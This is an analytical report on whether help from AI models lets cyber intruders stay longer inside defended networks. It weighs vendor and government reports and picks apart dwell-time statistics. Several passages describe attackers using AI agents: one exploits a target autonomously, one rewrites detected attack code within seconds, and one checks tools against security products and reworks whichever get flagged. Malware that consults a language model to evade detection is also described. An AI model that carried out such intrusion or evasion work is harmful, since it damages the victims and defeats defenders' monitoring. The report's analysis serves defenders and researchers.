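# Does help from AI models let attackers stay longer inside defended networks?

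## What it means for an intruder to persist and for a model to help

In computer security, persistence is an intruder's continued access to a network after the first break-in. Some intruders need very little of it, but others, chiefly spies, depend on it for months and put much of their skill into staying unnoticed. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now help attackers with many parts of their work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), judged it highly likely that AI would increase the "speed, scale and efficiency" of hostile actors. Whether AI also helps them stay inside a network is less settled. Tools, manuals and investigators' reports on long intrusions were public well before the first chatbot, so a model makes a difference only if it adds something to what attackers could already get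 from them.

### From break-in to discovery

An intrusion usually begins with reconnaissance, in which attackers learn what systems the target runs and who works there. They then get in through a software flaw, a stolen password or a deceived employee. Once inside, they secure a way to return, explore the network, gain wider permissions and move towards the systems that hold something valuable. Finally, they steal data, destroy it, lock it up for ransom or keep spying. In real operations, attackers return to earlier stages, and the number of steps depends on how finely the stages are divided. For *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, built a simulated corporate network (a "cyber range") in which a complete attack takes 32 steps.

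How long the attacker wants to remain depends on what he is after. A spy's reward arrives as a stream: next month's correspondence may be worth more than last month's, and discovery both cuts off the supply and warns the target. An extortionist is paid once, and he has to reveal himself to collect. He needs enough time to reach the systems whose loss would hurt, and after that every further hour gives the defenders another chance to stop him. (The contrast has exceptions. A saboteur may wait for months for an order that never comes, and an extortionist who wants to steal files first may take his time.)

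*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual review of cases handled by Google's investigation firm Mandiant, describes the same divide between criminals who aim for immediate impact and espionage groups that aim for "extreme persistence". In Mandiant's 2025 cases, the median time to discovery was 14 days overall but 122 days for espionage. Some criminal groups specialise in breaking in and then pass the access to a second group. The median delay before that hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

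Four terms describe what an intruder does between breaking in and being discovered. Persistence means keeping access to a network even after defenders fix the weakness that first let the intruder in. Lateral movement means moving from one compromised system to others in the same network. Evasion means avoiding detection by security tools or staff. Anti-forensics means removing or spoiling the traces that investigators rely on.

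Evasion and anti-forensics both conceal an intrusion. Evasion helps the intruder avoid detection during the stay, while anti-forensics limits what anyone can establish about the stay, including when it began. An intruder who is good at anti-forensics can therefore make a long stay look short.

Dwell time is the number of days from the start of a compromise to its discovery. Breakout time is the interval from an intruder's first access to movement onto a second system. Defenders who want to confine an intruder to one machine must react within that interval. Breakout time doesn't measure how long the intruder would otherwise have stayed, since an intruder can move within a minute and then remain inactive for a year. Dwell time is also not quite the same as persistence, because an intruder can keep access after being discovered if defenders fail to remove every route back in.

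### What counts as help

A model's contribution is usually called uplift, but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting uses of the word. Some researchers apply it to any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK institute ties it to bad actors and harmful tasks in the real world. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, which involves no human attacker.

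For intrusions, uplift is usefully defined as Y₁ − Y₀, where Y₁ is what an attacker achieves with a model and Y₀ is what the same attacker would have achieved without it. The outcome Y might be the number of days of unnoticed access, or the chance of keeping access for three months. Uplift can be zero, or negative if the model's bad advice or clumsy actions reveal the intruder.

A model's help should be measured against how long the same attacker would have stayed without it. If groups using models stayed longer than groups that did not, they might be better funded and more skilled, and might have stayed just as long without the models. Nobody can observe the same intrusion both with and without a model, so one of the two outcomes is always missing. Researchers who run trials get round this by assigning people at random to work with or without a model and comparing the averages. Analysts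 of real incidents cannot assign attackers at random, so they must estimate the missing outcome from past cases.

In the outcome "without a model", the attacker still has a search engine, free tools, and a large published literature in which security companies explain how earlier intruders operated. If, for example, a group would have kept its access for 100 days with those resources and keeps it for 110 days with a model added, the uplift is ten days. Crediting the model with all 110 would overstate its effect elevenfold. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) follows the same logic. It first uses historical frequencies and incident reports to estimate a "baseline risk" in a world where attackers use no language models, then estimates the "marginal risk" that the models add.

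Keeping AI help out of that baseline has become harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, describes the usual control group as having basic internet access but no AI tools. However, search engines now build AI into their results, and participants can turn to a commercial chatbot after hours. Both give the control group some of the help under study, which tends to make uplift look smaller than it is. Trials about hacking have the same problem.

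A model can also provide uplift without giving attackers new capabilities. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that when the NCSC described a rise in AI-assisted attacks in the autumn of 2026, it said the tools the AI systems were running gave a typical attacker no capability he could not already get. The agency still spoke of an uplift, because the attackers were working faster, searching more exhaustively and spending less. A model can therefore help with a method that is already public, since many people who could look it up never manage to carry it out.

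### Adviser, toolmaker, operator

A model can help an intruder by answering questions, writing and repairing tools, or running the operation itself. Evidence about one kind of help is poor evidence about the others.

As an adviser, the model explains and suggests while a person does the work. The person still has to ask a sensible question, recognise a wrong answer and act on a right one, so skill still matters a good deal. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which help took this form. RAND, an American research organisation, ran the trial for the UK institute.

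A model acts as a toolmaker when it produces software that a person or another program then uses. Threat analysts told Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, that hackers increasingly build bespoke software for each target, which makes it harder to recognise a group by the tools it leaves behind. Some malicious programs also consult a language model while they are running. Kutscher reports two families of such programs and gives evasion as their purpose. Of the uses described so far, this one bears most directly on how long intruders stay, though an attempt at evasion does not show that they stayed longer.

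A model working as an operator, or agent, repeatedly plans a step, runs a tool and uses the result to decide what to do next. Surrounding software, called a harness, manages the model's memory and determines when a human must step in. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference about an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. By Johnson's account, the attacker named the target and asked for a way in, but gave no instructions on method. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found a weakness and exploited it.

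Real cases mix these roles. In the attack that the security company Sysdig named JadePuffer, an agent that was already running the operation rewrote its own attack code in 31 seconds and carried on, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026). The distinction is still useful because results differ so much between roles. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, tested agents built on models available in April 2026 on the RAND trial's challenges. People with 2025 chatbots had almost never solved the harder challenges, even with eight hours. The agents solved every one in under an hour, at a total cost below 20 dollars. Both the model generation and the model's role had changed, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed, but it does show that weak results for chatbots as advisers are not evidence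 that agents will also do poorly.

Neither exercise included a defender trying to find and remove the intruder. That limits what the exercises can show about persistence, which is difficult mostly because defenders work against it. Early AI-assisted attackers may not have been especially good at persisting. Researchers told Axios that many such attacks still involved exposed servers, poorly hidden activity and prompts left in the malicious code. These are failures of evasion and anti-forensics, and an intruder who makes many of them is unlikely to remain undetected for months.

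### Two meanings of "persistent"

A "persistent" intruder can be one who keeps trying, as in ordinary English, or one who is still inside the network, which is the technical sense. Writers on AI and hacking use both meanings, often without saying which, so a reader who collects statements about "persistence" can easily end up with evidence for the wrong claim.

In a RAND study, for example, Aguirre and colleagues advise companies' security teams to keep patching known flaws and adapt to "the potential threat of increased attacker persistence from those misusing AI". They do not define the phrase. Their findings better fit the idea that attackers keep trying, though a security professional might well read it as a warning about longer stays. The closest finding is what they call "onboarding" uplift. Novices gained most on the opening questions, which the researchers attribute to some mixture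 of basic skills and "motivation to continue". That describes people who would otherwise have given up. Patching, which they recommend in the same sentence, is also mainly a way to keep attackers out. The trial gives no support to the longer-stay reading, because it reports how many participants completed the challenges and how fast, but not how long anyone remained undetected in a network.

The NCSC's remark is clearer. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), three officials wrote that what had changed was "how quickly and persistently threat actors can conduct attacks", words that Johnson quotes in full. Here "persistently" describes how attacks are carried out. Martin paraphrased the passage as a warning about attackers' "speed, scale and persistence", which replaced the ordinary adverb with a noun that has a technical meaning in this field. The rest of the post supports the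 ordinary sense. The officials warned of an attacker that "never gets tired of asking", and they described the activity as noisy and therefore easy to detect, whereas an intruder must avoid detection to stay for long. They allowed that future software might put stealth first.

The post does touch on persistence in the technical sense. According to Faisal's (2026) summary in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, some of the attacks left the attackers with a foothold inside the network for further activity by agents or people. Persistence starts with a foothold, but neither this detail nor the remark about persistent attacks shows how long these footholds lasted.

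The two senses of persistence overlap when defenders expel an attacker who then tries to get back in. The attacker may break in again the next day, and a tireless AI agent makes that easier to attempt. Each return is a new break-in with a new chance of detection, so its dwell time should be counted separately, even though the victim may feel that the intruder never left.

### Three questions in place of one

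The claim that help from models "lets attackers stay longer" could mean three things: intruders stay longer than they otherwise would, more people become able to manage a long stay, or a long stay takes less labour than before.

Only the first is directly about duration, and it requires comparing how many days the same attacker stays inside with and without a model. A model has less room to improve on what an experienced espionage group can do, because such a group already stays inside for months using public methods and its own expertise.

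The second claim concerns who the intruders are. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in a summary of Anthropic's reports on the misuse of its models, argues that carrying an attack from first access through lateral movement to theft or damage used to require more skill than most would-be attackers had, and that this barrier is weakening. Even if that is right, completing an attack once is easier than remaining unnoticed afterwards. The second claim can also be true while median dwell time falls. If models bring in enough novices whom defenders catch within a day, the median drops even though experienced groups stay as long as before.

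Labour is the easiest of the three to overlook because dwell time does not measure it. During a long intrusion, someone has to check that access still works, sort through what comes back, and respond when the defenders change something. Johnson reports that CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly delegate decisions to agents. If a group could delegate this work too, staff who once managed five networks might manage fifty, and the dwell time in each could stay the same.

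## Three answers and the case for each

Companies that investigate breaches or sell AI models have given three main answers. The first is that models have added little to public tradecraft, the attack knowledge and tools that anyone can find without a model. The second is that models do help intruders stay, because they make it easier to recover when defenders detect a tool. The third is that AI mainly makes intrusions faster, so defenders who track how long intruders stay are measuring the wrong thing. None of these companies set out to study persistence, and their positions on it mostly follow from broader claims about AI and hacking.

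### Little beyond what was already public

Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) reviews 661 cases that the British security company handled between November 2024 and October 2025. The company wrote that, apart from phishing and other scams, the AI transformation of the threat that people had predicted for years "just didn't happen". Attackers used the same methods as before, and the list of their 30 most common tools differed from the previous year's in only five places. Responders verified a single use of generative AI by an attacker, a faked video that the recipient reported so promptly that no investigation followed.

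Kutscher gave a similar assessment for Mandiant, based on more than 500,000 hours of investigation. Mandiant saw attackers using AI in 2025, including in malicious software, but it does not regard that as the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. It traces the vast majority of successful intrusions to "fundamental human and systemic failures".

The case against longer stays starts from incentives, because attackers had little reason to change methods that were still working. "Why go to the trouble of leveraging AI", Sophos asks, when familiar methods still work so well? Where its investigators could confirm which software flaw an attacker had used, the attack came a median of 322 days after the vendor's warning or fix. Attackers who can still exploit flaws that old have little need of a model.

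How long attackers stay also depends heavily on what the victim fails to monitor or fix. One of the company's case studies describes a phishing attacker who kept access to an organisation's email accounts for nearly a week. The organisation was slow to reset stolen credentials, and its login sessions stayed valid long enough for the attacker to reuse one days later. The case study doesn't mention AI, and the attacker didn't need it. Kutscher describes espionage groups that stay much longer, on network devices that typically lack standard security monitoring. One of their backdoors has stayed in place for nearly 400 days, while many organisations keep logs for only 90. These devices have little monitoring to evade, with or without a model's help, and the groups were skilled before language models existed.

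A later and different argument comes from *AI, Automation and Attacks*, an opinion piece by Unit 42, the investigation team of the American security company Palo Alto Networks. Andy Piazza, who directs the team's threat intelligence, said that it had not observed a meaningful shift in capabilities. He reasoned that the ways of compromising a system depend on that system's technology, regardless of the attacker's. If so, a model can help an attacker find and use the existing methods but cannot add many new ones. Piazza also thought that market demand for "AI impact" made AI-assisted campaigns look more common than they were. He expected his assessment to change as more attackers took up AI.

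The evidence for this view has two weaknesses. First, investigators see only the traces in a network, and an attacker who asked a chatbot for advice may leave the same traces as one who read a manual. Sophos admits that it is nearly impossible to prove that AI wrote a phishing email. The count of one verified case therefore covers only what investigators could prove, and the true number is probably much higher. Second, both verdicts concern 2025, before most of the reported attacks in which AI agents did the work themselves. Sophos named automation and orchestration as obvious next uses of AI and told readers to watch for them in the following year.

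### Cheaper recovery from detection

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) contains the most developed argument on the other side. Anthropic makes the Claude models and can see some of what its customers do with them. The argument begins with a long-standing cycle in espionage. A group builds its own tools to avoid detection, uses them until defenders learn to recognise them, and then has to build new ones. Good detection therefore made more work for spies even when it did not catch them.

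The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. When defenders learn to recognise a tool, the intruder must alter or replace it.
2. Most of the cost of replacement is skilled labour.
3. Models now supply that labour quickly and cheaply.
4. Detecting a tool therefore costs the intruder much less than it did.

Anthropic concludes that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders". Its main example is an espionage operation, consistent with public reporting on a Russian group, in which AI agents checked whether security products recognised the attackers' tools and reworked any that the products detected. The company also argues more generally that attackers now delegate reconnaissance, tool development and the sorting of stolen data to models, and that this work used to separate well-funded operations from the rest.

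The first premise holds for only one kind of detection. Anthropic writes of "static detections alone", which recognise a tool by fixed features, such as a known piece of code. Other systems look for unusual behaviour and can still catch a rebuilt tool that behaves as the old one did. Kutscher recommends that defenders move towards behavioural detection because attackers change their tools and infrastructure so fast. Anthropic also says only that capable attackers can outpace traditional detection "at least in theory".

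Even if all three premises are true, they show only that replacing tools costs attackers less, which doesn't by itself mean longer stays. Suppose defenders notice an intruder's tools once every 100 days on average, and half of those discoveries end the stay, either because the defenders expel him or because he decides that new tools aren't worth the money. The average stay is then 200 days. Cheaper replacement lengthens it only if discoveries become rarer or a smaller share of them end the stay. If discoveries came every 150 days and half still ended the stay, the average would rise to 300 days. But if an intruder would have paid for new tools anyway, and defenders notice and expel him as often as before, cheaper tools save him money without lengthening his stay.

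Help from AI models could plausibly let attackers stay longer in two ways. Attackers could rework their tools before defenders find them in a victim's network, which would make discoveries rarer. They would also have less reason to give up if they could replace their tools with almost no effort. But defenders who find a hostile tool in their network usually start looking for whatever else the intruder has done, and a new version of the tool doesn't stop that search.

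Much also depends on how fast defenders respond. Saxton (2026), in *Three hours from a stolen token to full admin*, applies Anthropic's argument to the British public sector, where a new detection rule can take weeks to go live. If attackers can rebuild a tool faster than that, the rule may already be out of date when it goes live. The three hours in the title are how long an attacker took to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in a criminal case from Anthropic's report, not how long a spy needs to replace a detected tool.

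Models may also help attackers maintain access. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware attacker who used agents to set up several overlapping ways back into the network. The investigators think agents make it easier to maintain and test all of these at once. Anthropic also reports that criminals created new credentials to keep their access after a password change, and that scheduled jobs renewed an espionage group's stolen access with no human involved.

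These observations come closest to persistence in the technical sense, and they make the mechanism believable, but they do not show that attackers stayed longer. The whole ransomware intrusion took less than ten hours. Anthropic assesses uplift by "speed, scale, and depth", not by duration.

### Speed as the thing to watch

Microsoft (2026) writes in its annual *Digital Defense Report* that AI "has compressed the security cycle from days to minutes". Microsoft's *2026 Digital Defense Report* (2026), a shorter web article about the same findings, describes parts of an attack shrinking "from days to seconds", so even Microsoft is somewhat imprecise about the size of the effect. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), which draws on more than 750 major incidents, also puts faster attacks first among its findings on AI.

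The reasoning is clearest for theft and extortion, where the harm occurs when the attacker reaches the files or systems he came for. If AI helps attackers reach them sooner and defenders don't respond correspondingly faster, more attacks succeed, regardless of how long attackers stay. Palo Alto Networks tells defenders that the first minutes after a break-in can decide whether an incident becomes a breach.

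Dwell time could then fall even as security gets worse. Imagine that thieves once needed four days to find and copy a company's files, and that the company usually discovered them on the sixth day. With AI they need two hours, and better monitoring finds them after one day. Dwell time has dropped from six days to one, but the thieves still leave with the files, and the company's time to stop them has shrunk from four days to two hours.

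This view does not require new kinds of attack. *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (Coker, 2026) reports that the company's researchers had seen no new methods among attackers' uses of AI, but wrote that the increase in scale and speed created "an immediate problem for defenders". Microsoft's digest of the report for security chiefs (Microsoft, 2026) attributes a similar idea to the company's own test attackers, that AI sharply reduces the effort needed to find and exploit existing paths. The digest also says that the volume of AI-run attacks remains low and that people still give meaningful direction to most complex intrusions.

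The emphasis on speed doesn't fully answer the question about persistence, because spies need months of access however quick their tools are. The companies do not deny this. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) lists persistence and evasion among the attack stages where AI appears, and it mentions that AI lets attackers produce fake identities at scale. Microsoft's list of ten takeaways (2026) warns of "stealthier attacks" as well as faster ones. The claim about speed is best read as advice on what most defenders should worry about first, and it leaves open whether some intruders are staying longer.

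### How all three can be partly right

Each argument fits some attackers better than others. Sophos draws 84% of its cases from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, and many of those cases involve ransomware or stolen passwords. Its conclusion is therefore good evidence about everyday crime against such organisations and weaker evidence about foreign intelligence services. The argument about easy replacement applies best to groups that build their own tools and want to remain for months. The argument about speed applies best to extortionists and to thieves who can take everything in one visit.

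In a single year, most intruders might get in with stolen passwords and no help from AI, extortionists might finish sooner, and a few espionage groups might keep their access longer. The average time inside the network could rise or fall depending on how many cases of each kind an investigator happened to handle.

The evidence also covers different periods. The cases in the Sophos review end in October 2025, and the operations that Anthropic describes begin in December. Sophos and Anthropic could both be right if little had changed by the autumn but something changed over the winter. The timing can't fully explain the disagreement, since Piazza still saw no meaningful shift in capabilities when he spoke in 2026.

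Anthropic, Microsoft and Sophos hardly disagree about the methods attackers use. Anthropic writes that none of the operations it describes depended on an entirely novel technique, and Microsoft and Sophos found much the same. But Sophos concludes from this that defenders need the same basic controls as before, while Anthropic concludes that the economics of attacks have changed. Both can be true, because a method can become much cheaper to use without becoming harder to stop.

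### What the sources sell

Every company quoted here tends to give advice that favours what it sells. Sophos, which sells investigations and round-the-clock monitoring, says that AI has changed little and advises readers to collect more telemetry, the records that devices and software send to a defender's monitoring systems. It also reports that customers with continuous monitoring did better than those who called for help after an attack. Kutscher is a vice president in the Google business that sells Mandiant's investigations and security tests, and the same post offers help with AI-powered defence. Unit 42 ends its account of the ransomware case by recommending a Palo Alto Networks service against AI-driven threats. Microsoft, which sells both AI and security software, urges customers to "defend with AI".

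Anthropic's position is more awkward because the attackers misused its own product. Admitting this is embarrassing, which makes the basic facts easier to believe. But a report on misuse also advertises how capable the models are and how well the company polices them. Anthropic says that it chose its most notable and novel cases and that they aren't typical misuse.

The sceptical verdicts are somewhat more credible because security companies could easily use fear of AI to sell their products, and Sophos and Mandiant both passed up much of that opportunity. But this only adds so much credibility, since a message about neglected basics helps sell monitoring and investigations nearly as well.

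### Where the views really part

One dispute is about what dwell time measures. Kutscher thinks the latest rise in Mandiant's median probably reflects attackers' growing sophistication, particularly in evading defences. Sophos attributes a lower figure in its own cases to both faster attackers and faster defenders. If dwell time can fall either because defenders are catching intruders or because intruders are finishing early, we can conclude little from the figure until someone separates the two causes.

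Another question is whether people gain anything from a model that they could not get from a search engine. If models add little, attackers with and without them should perform about equally. Comparing the two groups is a weaker test of the argument about easy replacement, which requires only that models save experts time. A trial with novices would neither refute nor confirm that argument, whether they gained nothing or a lot.

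Agents create a different problem for intruders, because an agent's activity may give them away. Sophos expects the added speed and volume of activity, especially from unskilled attackers, to create noise that defenders can use. Unit 42 found that agents leave recognisable signs, but that an attacker who runs them through the victim's own AI services can hide their traffic among the traffic defenders expect. Laboratory tests have not settled whether agents make intruders easier to detect. In the most impressive tests that Microsoft cites, models completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company, but the simulation included no defenders.

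A provider can see an attacker asking a model to rework a tool, which an investigator at the victim's end may never learn. Providers' cases are therefore strong evidence that the attacker used the model and fairly strong evidence of what he wanted from it. They are weak evidence that he spent extra days inside a network, because nobody knows how long he would have stayed without the model. Sceptics can accept every fact in Anthropic's report and still doubt that any stay grew longer.

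Whether faster attacks lead to shorter stays depends on what attackers do with the time they save. A thief who can empty a database in an hour may leave at once. He may also use the saved time to attack more victims, and Anthropic expects cheaper attacks to encourage such high-volume work. A spy could copy the archive on the first day and then stay to collect new material, in which case he would work faster and also remain longer.

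The deepest disagreement is over whether the length of a stay depends on the attacker's skill or on how well defenders can see their own network. In more than 90% of the incidents that Palo Alto Networks investigated, misconfigurations or gaps in security coverage materially helped the attacker. In many, the evidence was already in the logs, but staff had to piece it together from disconnected sources while the attack went on. If intruders can stay because of such gaps, extra skill helps them little, and better monitoring would shorten stays whether or not they use a model. If skill is the limit, models could lengthen the stays of the many attackers who lack it. The two explanations are hard to separate because part of an intruder's skill is knowing which parts of a network are unmonitored.

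## What dwell-time figures can and cannot show

Dwell time is the natural place to look for evidence that AI models help intruders stay longer. Mandiant and Sophos each publish a median every year, and they currently report opposite trends. Kutscher puts Mandiant's median at 14 days for 2025, up from 11 in 2024. Sophos (2026) reported that its own had "declined to three days". Both figures come from real intrusions, but neither company set out to measure the effect of AI, and both medians can change for reasons unrelated to how well intruders hide.

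### Mandiant's series since 2011

The table gives Mandiant's median dwell time for each year and the share of victims who discovered the intrusion themselves. The others learned of it from an outside organization, such as the police or a security company, or from the attacker, usually in a ransom note.

| Year | Median dwell time (days) | Victims who found the intrusion themselves |
|---|---|---|
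| 2011 | 416 | 6% |
| 2012 | 243 | 37% |
| 2013 | 229 | 33% |
| 2014 | 205 | 31% |
| 2015 | 146 | 47% |
| 2016 | 99 | 53% |
| 2017 | 101 | 62% |
| 2018 | 78 | 59% |
| 2019 | 56 | 47% |
| 2020 | 24 | 59% |
| 2021 | 21 | 53% |
| 2022 | 16 | 37% |
| 2023 | 10 | 46% |
| 2024 | 11 | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 | 52% |

Nearly all of the fall in median dwell time came before attackers had chatbots. The median was down to 16 days in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November that year. Since then it has moved between 10 and 16 days. It has risen since 2023 but fallen since 2022, so the apparent trend in the age of chatbots depends on the starting year. Mandiant (2025) described the one-day rise in 2024 as the first since it began publishing the report in 2010, but in its own series the median also rose from 99 days in 2016 to 101 in 2017, when no language model could have been the cause.

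Victims detected 52% of intrusions themselves in 2025, up from 43% in 2024, but this improvement is weak evidence of how long intruders had been inside. Victims found 62% of intrusions themselves in 2017, when the median dwell time was 101 days, and only 37% in 2022, when it was 16 days.

Within a single year, median dwell time varies with how victims learn of an intrusion. In 2025 it was 9 days when victims found the intruder themselves, 26 when an outside body told them and 7 when the attacker did. *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) gives similar medians of 10, 26 and 5 days for 2024. The overall median rose by three days in 2025, but changes in how victims learned of intrusions do not explain the rise. More victims found the intruder themselves that year, and such discoveries come fairly early, so one would expect the overall median to have stayed level or fallen.

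Mandiant's median dwell time for all intrusions that victims learned of from someone else, whether an outside body or the attacker, rose from 11 days to 25. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* repeats this rise as a finding, but it is poor evidence that intruders became harder to find. The median for cases reported by outside bodies did not change, and the median for cases disclosed by the attackers rose by only two days. A combined median of 25 would require an unusual distribution of cases, and a change in what Mandiant counted or an error in the table is at least as likely.

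The distribution of dwell times is more useful. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of intrusions discovered within a week fell from 45.1% to 41.5%. The share lasting between a week and a month rose from 17.6% to 20.1%, and the share lasting one to six months rose from 23.9% to 26.7%. But the share lasting more than six months fell from 13.4% to 11.6%, and it had been 32% in 2018. If AI had been helping the most patient intruders stay longer, that share should have grown.

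These changes are small. In 2024, half of all cases were discovered within 11 days and 45.1% within seven, so about five in every hundred were discovered on days 8 to 11, or slightly more than one per day. At that rate, a three-day rise in the median means that three or four cases in every hundred moved from below the old median to above it.

### Why Sophos reports a decline

Sophos's headline median dwell time combines two kinds of case. Its incident response team takes emergency calls from organisations that have discovered an attack. Its managed detection and response team watches customers' networks around the clock and handles whatever it finds. In each of the last two reports, the combined median has moved in the opposite direction from the median for emergency cases.

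| Cases from | All cases (days) | Emergency cases (days) | Monitored customers (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 4 | not included |
| 2024 | 2 | 7 | 2 or less |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Sophos (2025) acknowledged that its headline dwell time fell from four days to two in 2024 largely because it had added monitored customers to its data. Shier, Gunn and Wood (2025), in *It takes two*, describe the four earlier years of data as coming from emergency cases alone, so the like-for-like comparison is between the earlier four days and the seven days they report for emergency cases in 2024. On that comparison, dwell time rose by three days.

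In Sophos's latest report, the median dwell time for all cases rose to three days from two in the previous report, yet Sophos calls this a decrease. The only comparison it gives is for emergency cases, where dwell time fell 29% from the year before, which matches a drop from seven days to five. The word "decline" therefore seems to refer to emergency cases.

A change in how cases were split between the two teams can't explain why the overall figure rose, because the split was practically the same in both years. Monitored customers supplied 69% of the latest cases. In 2024, according to the published shares, ransomware made up 40% of all cases, 65% of emergency cases and 29% of monitored ones, which is possible only if about 31% of all cases were emergency cases and 69% were monitored.

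Sophos attributes the fall to faster attackers and faster defenders, and says the improvement was particularly notable among monitored customers. The figures only partly support this. The median of two groups combined must lie between the medians of the two groups. In 2024 the median was seven days for emergency cases and two days for all cases, so it must have been two days or less for monitored customers. Their median in the following report was two days, so it did not fall and may have risen.

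Emergency cases got shorter, but Sophos's mix of clients had also changed. The latest report includes emergency cases from Secureworks, a security company that Sophos bought in February 2025, while the previous one left them out. Sophos had also begun to offer investigations by the hour, and suspects that this service explains a fourfold increase in attempts to misuse business email accounts. Organisations can now afford to call when something merely looks suspicious, and such calls probably come early in an intrusion. These small investigations count as emergency cases without ransomware, for which the median dwell time fell from 11.5 days to 6. The hourly service may therefore explain some of that fall.

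Other companies' figures make the choice of clients look even more important. Black Hat MEA's *Detection at dusk* (2025) reports that Unit 42's median fell from 13 days to 7 in 2024. For the same year, Mandiant reported a rise to 11 days and Sophos reported a fall to 2. All three figures can be accurate, because each company describes the intrusions that its own customers brought to it, which are not a sample of intrusions in general.

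### How an intrusion becomes a statistic

Dwell-time figures include an intrusion only if someone discovers it and the victim is, or becomes, a client of the company that publishes the figures. Investigators must then work out when the intruder arrived. Sophos's analysts excluded the year's investigations that they couldn't clarify, which left 661. A case is more likely to stay unclear if the intruder hid his traces well, so the data may leave out some well-hidden intrusions.

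Dwell-time figures never include intruders whom nobody finds, and they include long stays only once the intruder is found. Someone who breaks in on 1 July 2025 counts in the 2025 figures only if he is found by the end of December, so his recorded stay can be at most six months. If a model helps him hide until the summer of 2026, his case is missing from the 2025 figures. Better hiding therefore at first removes long stays from the data, which makes the year look better than it was.

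Start dates are uncertain too. Mandiant counts from the first evidence of malicious activity, but the earliest surviving evidence may date from long after the break-in. Suppose an intruder goes undetected for 180 days in an organisation that keeps its logs for only 90. If no older evidence remains, investigators will record a stay of about 90 days. Attackers can also shorten the record deliberately by clearing logs, which Shier and colleagues found had happened in about 17% of Sophos's 2024 cases. If models make anti-forensics easier, measured dwell time will fall while real stays remain the same or grow.

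The recorded end of an intrusion depends on who is monitoring the network. In Sophos's 2024 data, intruders who did not deploy ransomware lasted a median of 11.5 days in emergency cases and one day in monitored networks. The two groups used similar methods. In each of three categories (tools, built-in programs and other techniques), six to eight of the ten most common were the same in both groups. An earlier Sophos analysis of emergency cases also found few differences in method between stays of up to five days and longer ones.

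This supports the view that monitoring matters more than the attacker's skill, but the gap between one day and 11.5 days exaggerates the benefit of monitoring. When the monitoring team stops a ransomware attack early, Sophos records it as a network breach, so the cases "without ransomware" include attempted ransomware attacks that the team caught quickly. The team also opens cases on events that an unmonitored organisation would never have noticed.

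Neither company reports separate medians for intruders who used AI models and those who didn't, which is the largest gap in the figures for this question. Separating them would be hard, because the traces intruders leave in a network rarely show whether they used a model. Sophos's responders could verify only one use of generative AI, the faked video, and it has no dwell time because it led to no intrusion.

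### How the median can rise when nobody stays longer

Suppose a company investigates 100 intrusions in a year. Eighty are criminal intrusions lasting from 1 to 20 days, with four of each length. The other 20 are espionage cases lasting more than 100 days. Forty-eight of the 100 intrusions last 12 days or less, and 52 last 13 days or less, so the median dwell time is 13 days.

The next year the company again investigates 100 intrusions, but 60 are crimes and 40 are espionage. The crimes are again spread evenly, with three for each length of stay from 1 to 20 days. Stays of 16 days or less account for 48 cases, so the median is 17 days. That is almost a third higher than the year before, although neither criminals nor spies are staying longer.

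The median can also remain unchanged even if AI helps spies stay much longer. Suppose the 20 spies in the first year had each stayed for 150 days, and AI then doubled those stays to 300. The median would still be 13 days, because it depends on how many cases lie above the middle, not on how far above they lie.

Something like the first change seems to have happened at Mandiant. Kutscher thought attackers' growing sophistication probably explained the rise. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), an edition for executives, attributes it largely to long-term espionage and to North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities to earn money for the regime. Both kinds of case had a median dwell time of 122 days. The full report also cites the number of such incidents. Espionage groups rose from 8% to 16% of the groups Mandiant observed, while financially motivated groups fell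 from 55% to 41%.

A rough calculation shows how much a change in the mix of cases could move the median. It assumes that espionage made up 8 of every 100 cases in 2024 and 16 in 2025, and that one espionage case in eight comes to light within 11 days. The median in 2024 was 11 days, so 50 cases had come to light by then, made up of one espionage case and 49 of the other 92. If the other cases came to light just as quickly in 2025, 45 of the 84 would have done so within 11 days, as would two espionage cases, for a total of 47. Around that point, slightly more than one case comes to light each day, so reaching 50 takes about three more days. That makes the median 14 days, the figure Mandiant reported.

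The match is partly luck, because Mandiant's percentages count groups, and one group can be responsible for many cases. The shift seems smaller when measured by cases, as the share of investigations in which attackers tried to make money fell from 35% to 30%. If five cases in a hundred changed from other crimes to espionage, the same method gives a rise of about two days. A change in the kinds of case could therefore explain most, or perhaps all, of the increase.

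That leaves little for growing sophistication to explain. Kutscher's remark could still be true in the sense that spies are more sophisticated than thieves, so a year with more spies has more sophisticated intruders on average, even if no group has become better at hiding. To show that groups had improved, Mandiant would have to compare espionage cases in 2025 with those in earlier years, but it gives no earlier figure to compare with the 122 days. If anything, the drop in stays of more than six months is evidence against such an improvement.

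The North Korean cases are a poor guide to persistence because these workers log in with accounts that their employer gave them. Their dwell time is roughly how long they work there before somebody becomes suspicious. They also cannot have contributed much to the rise, since malicious insiders of every kind rose only from 5% to 6% of cases.

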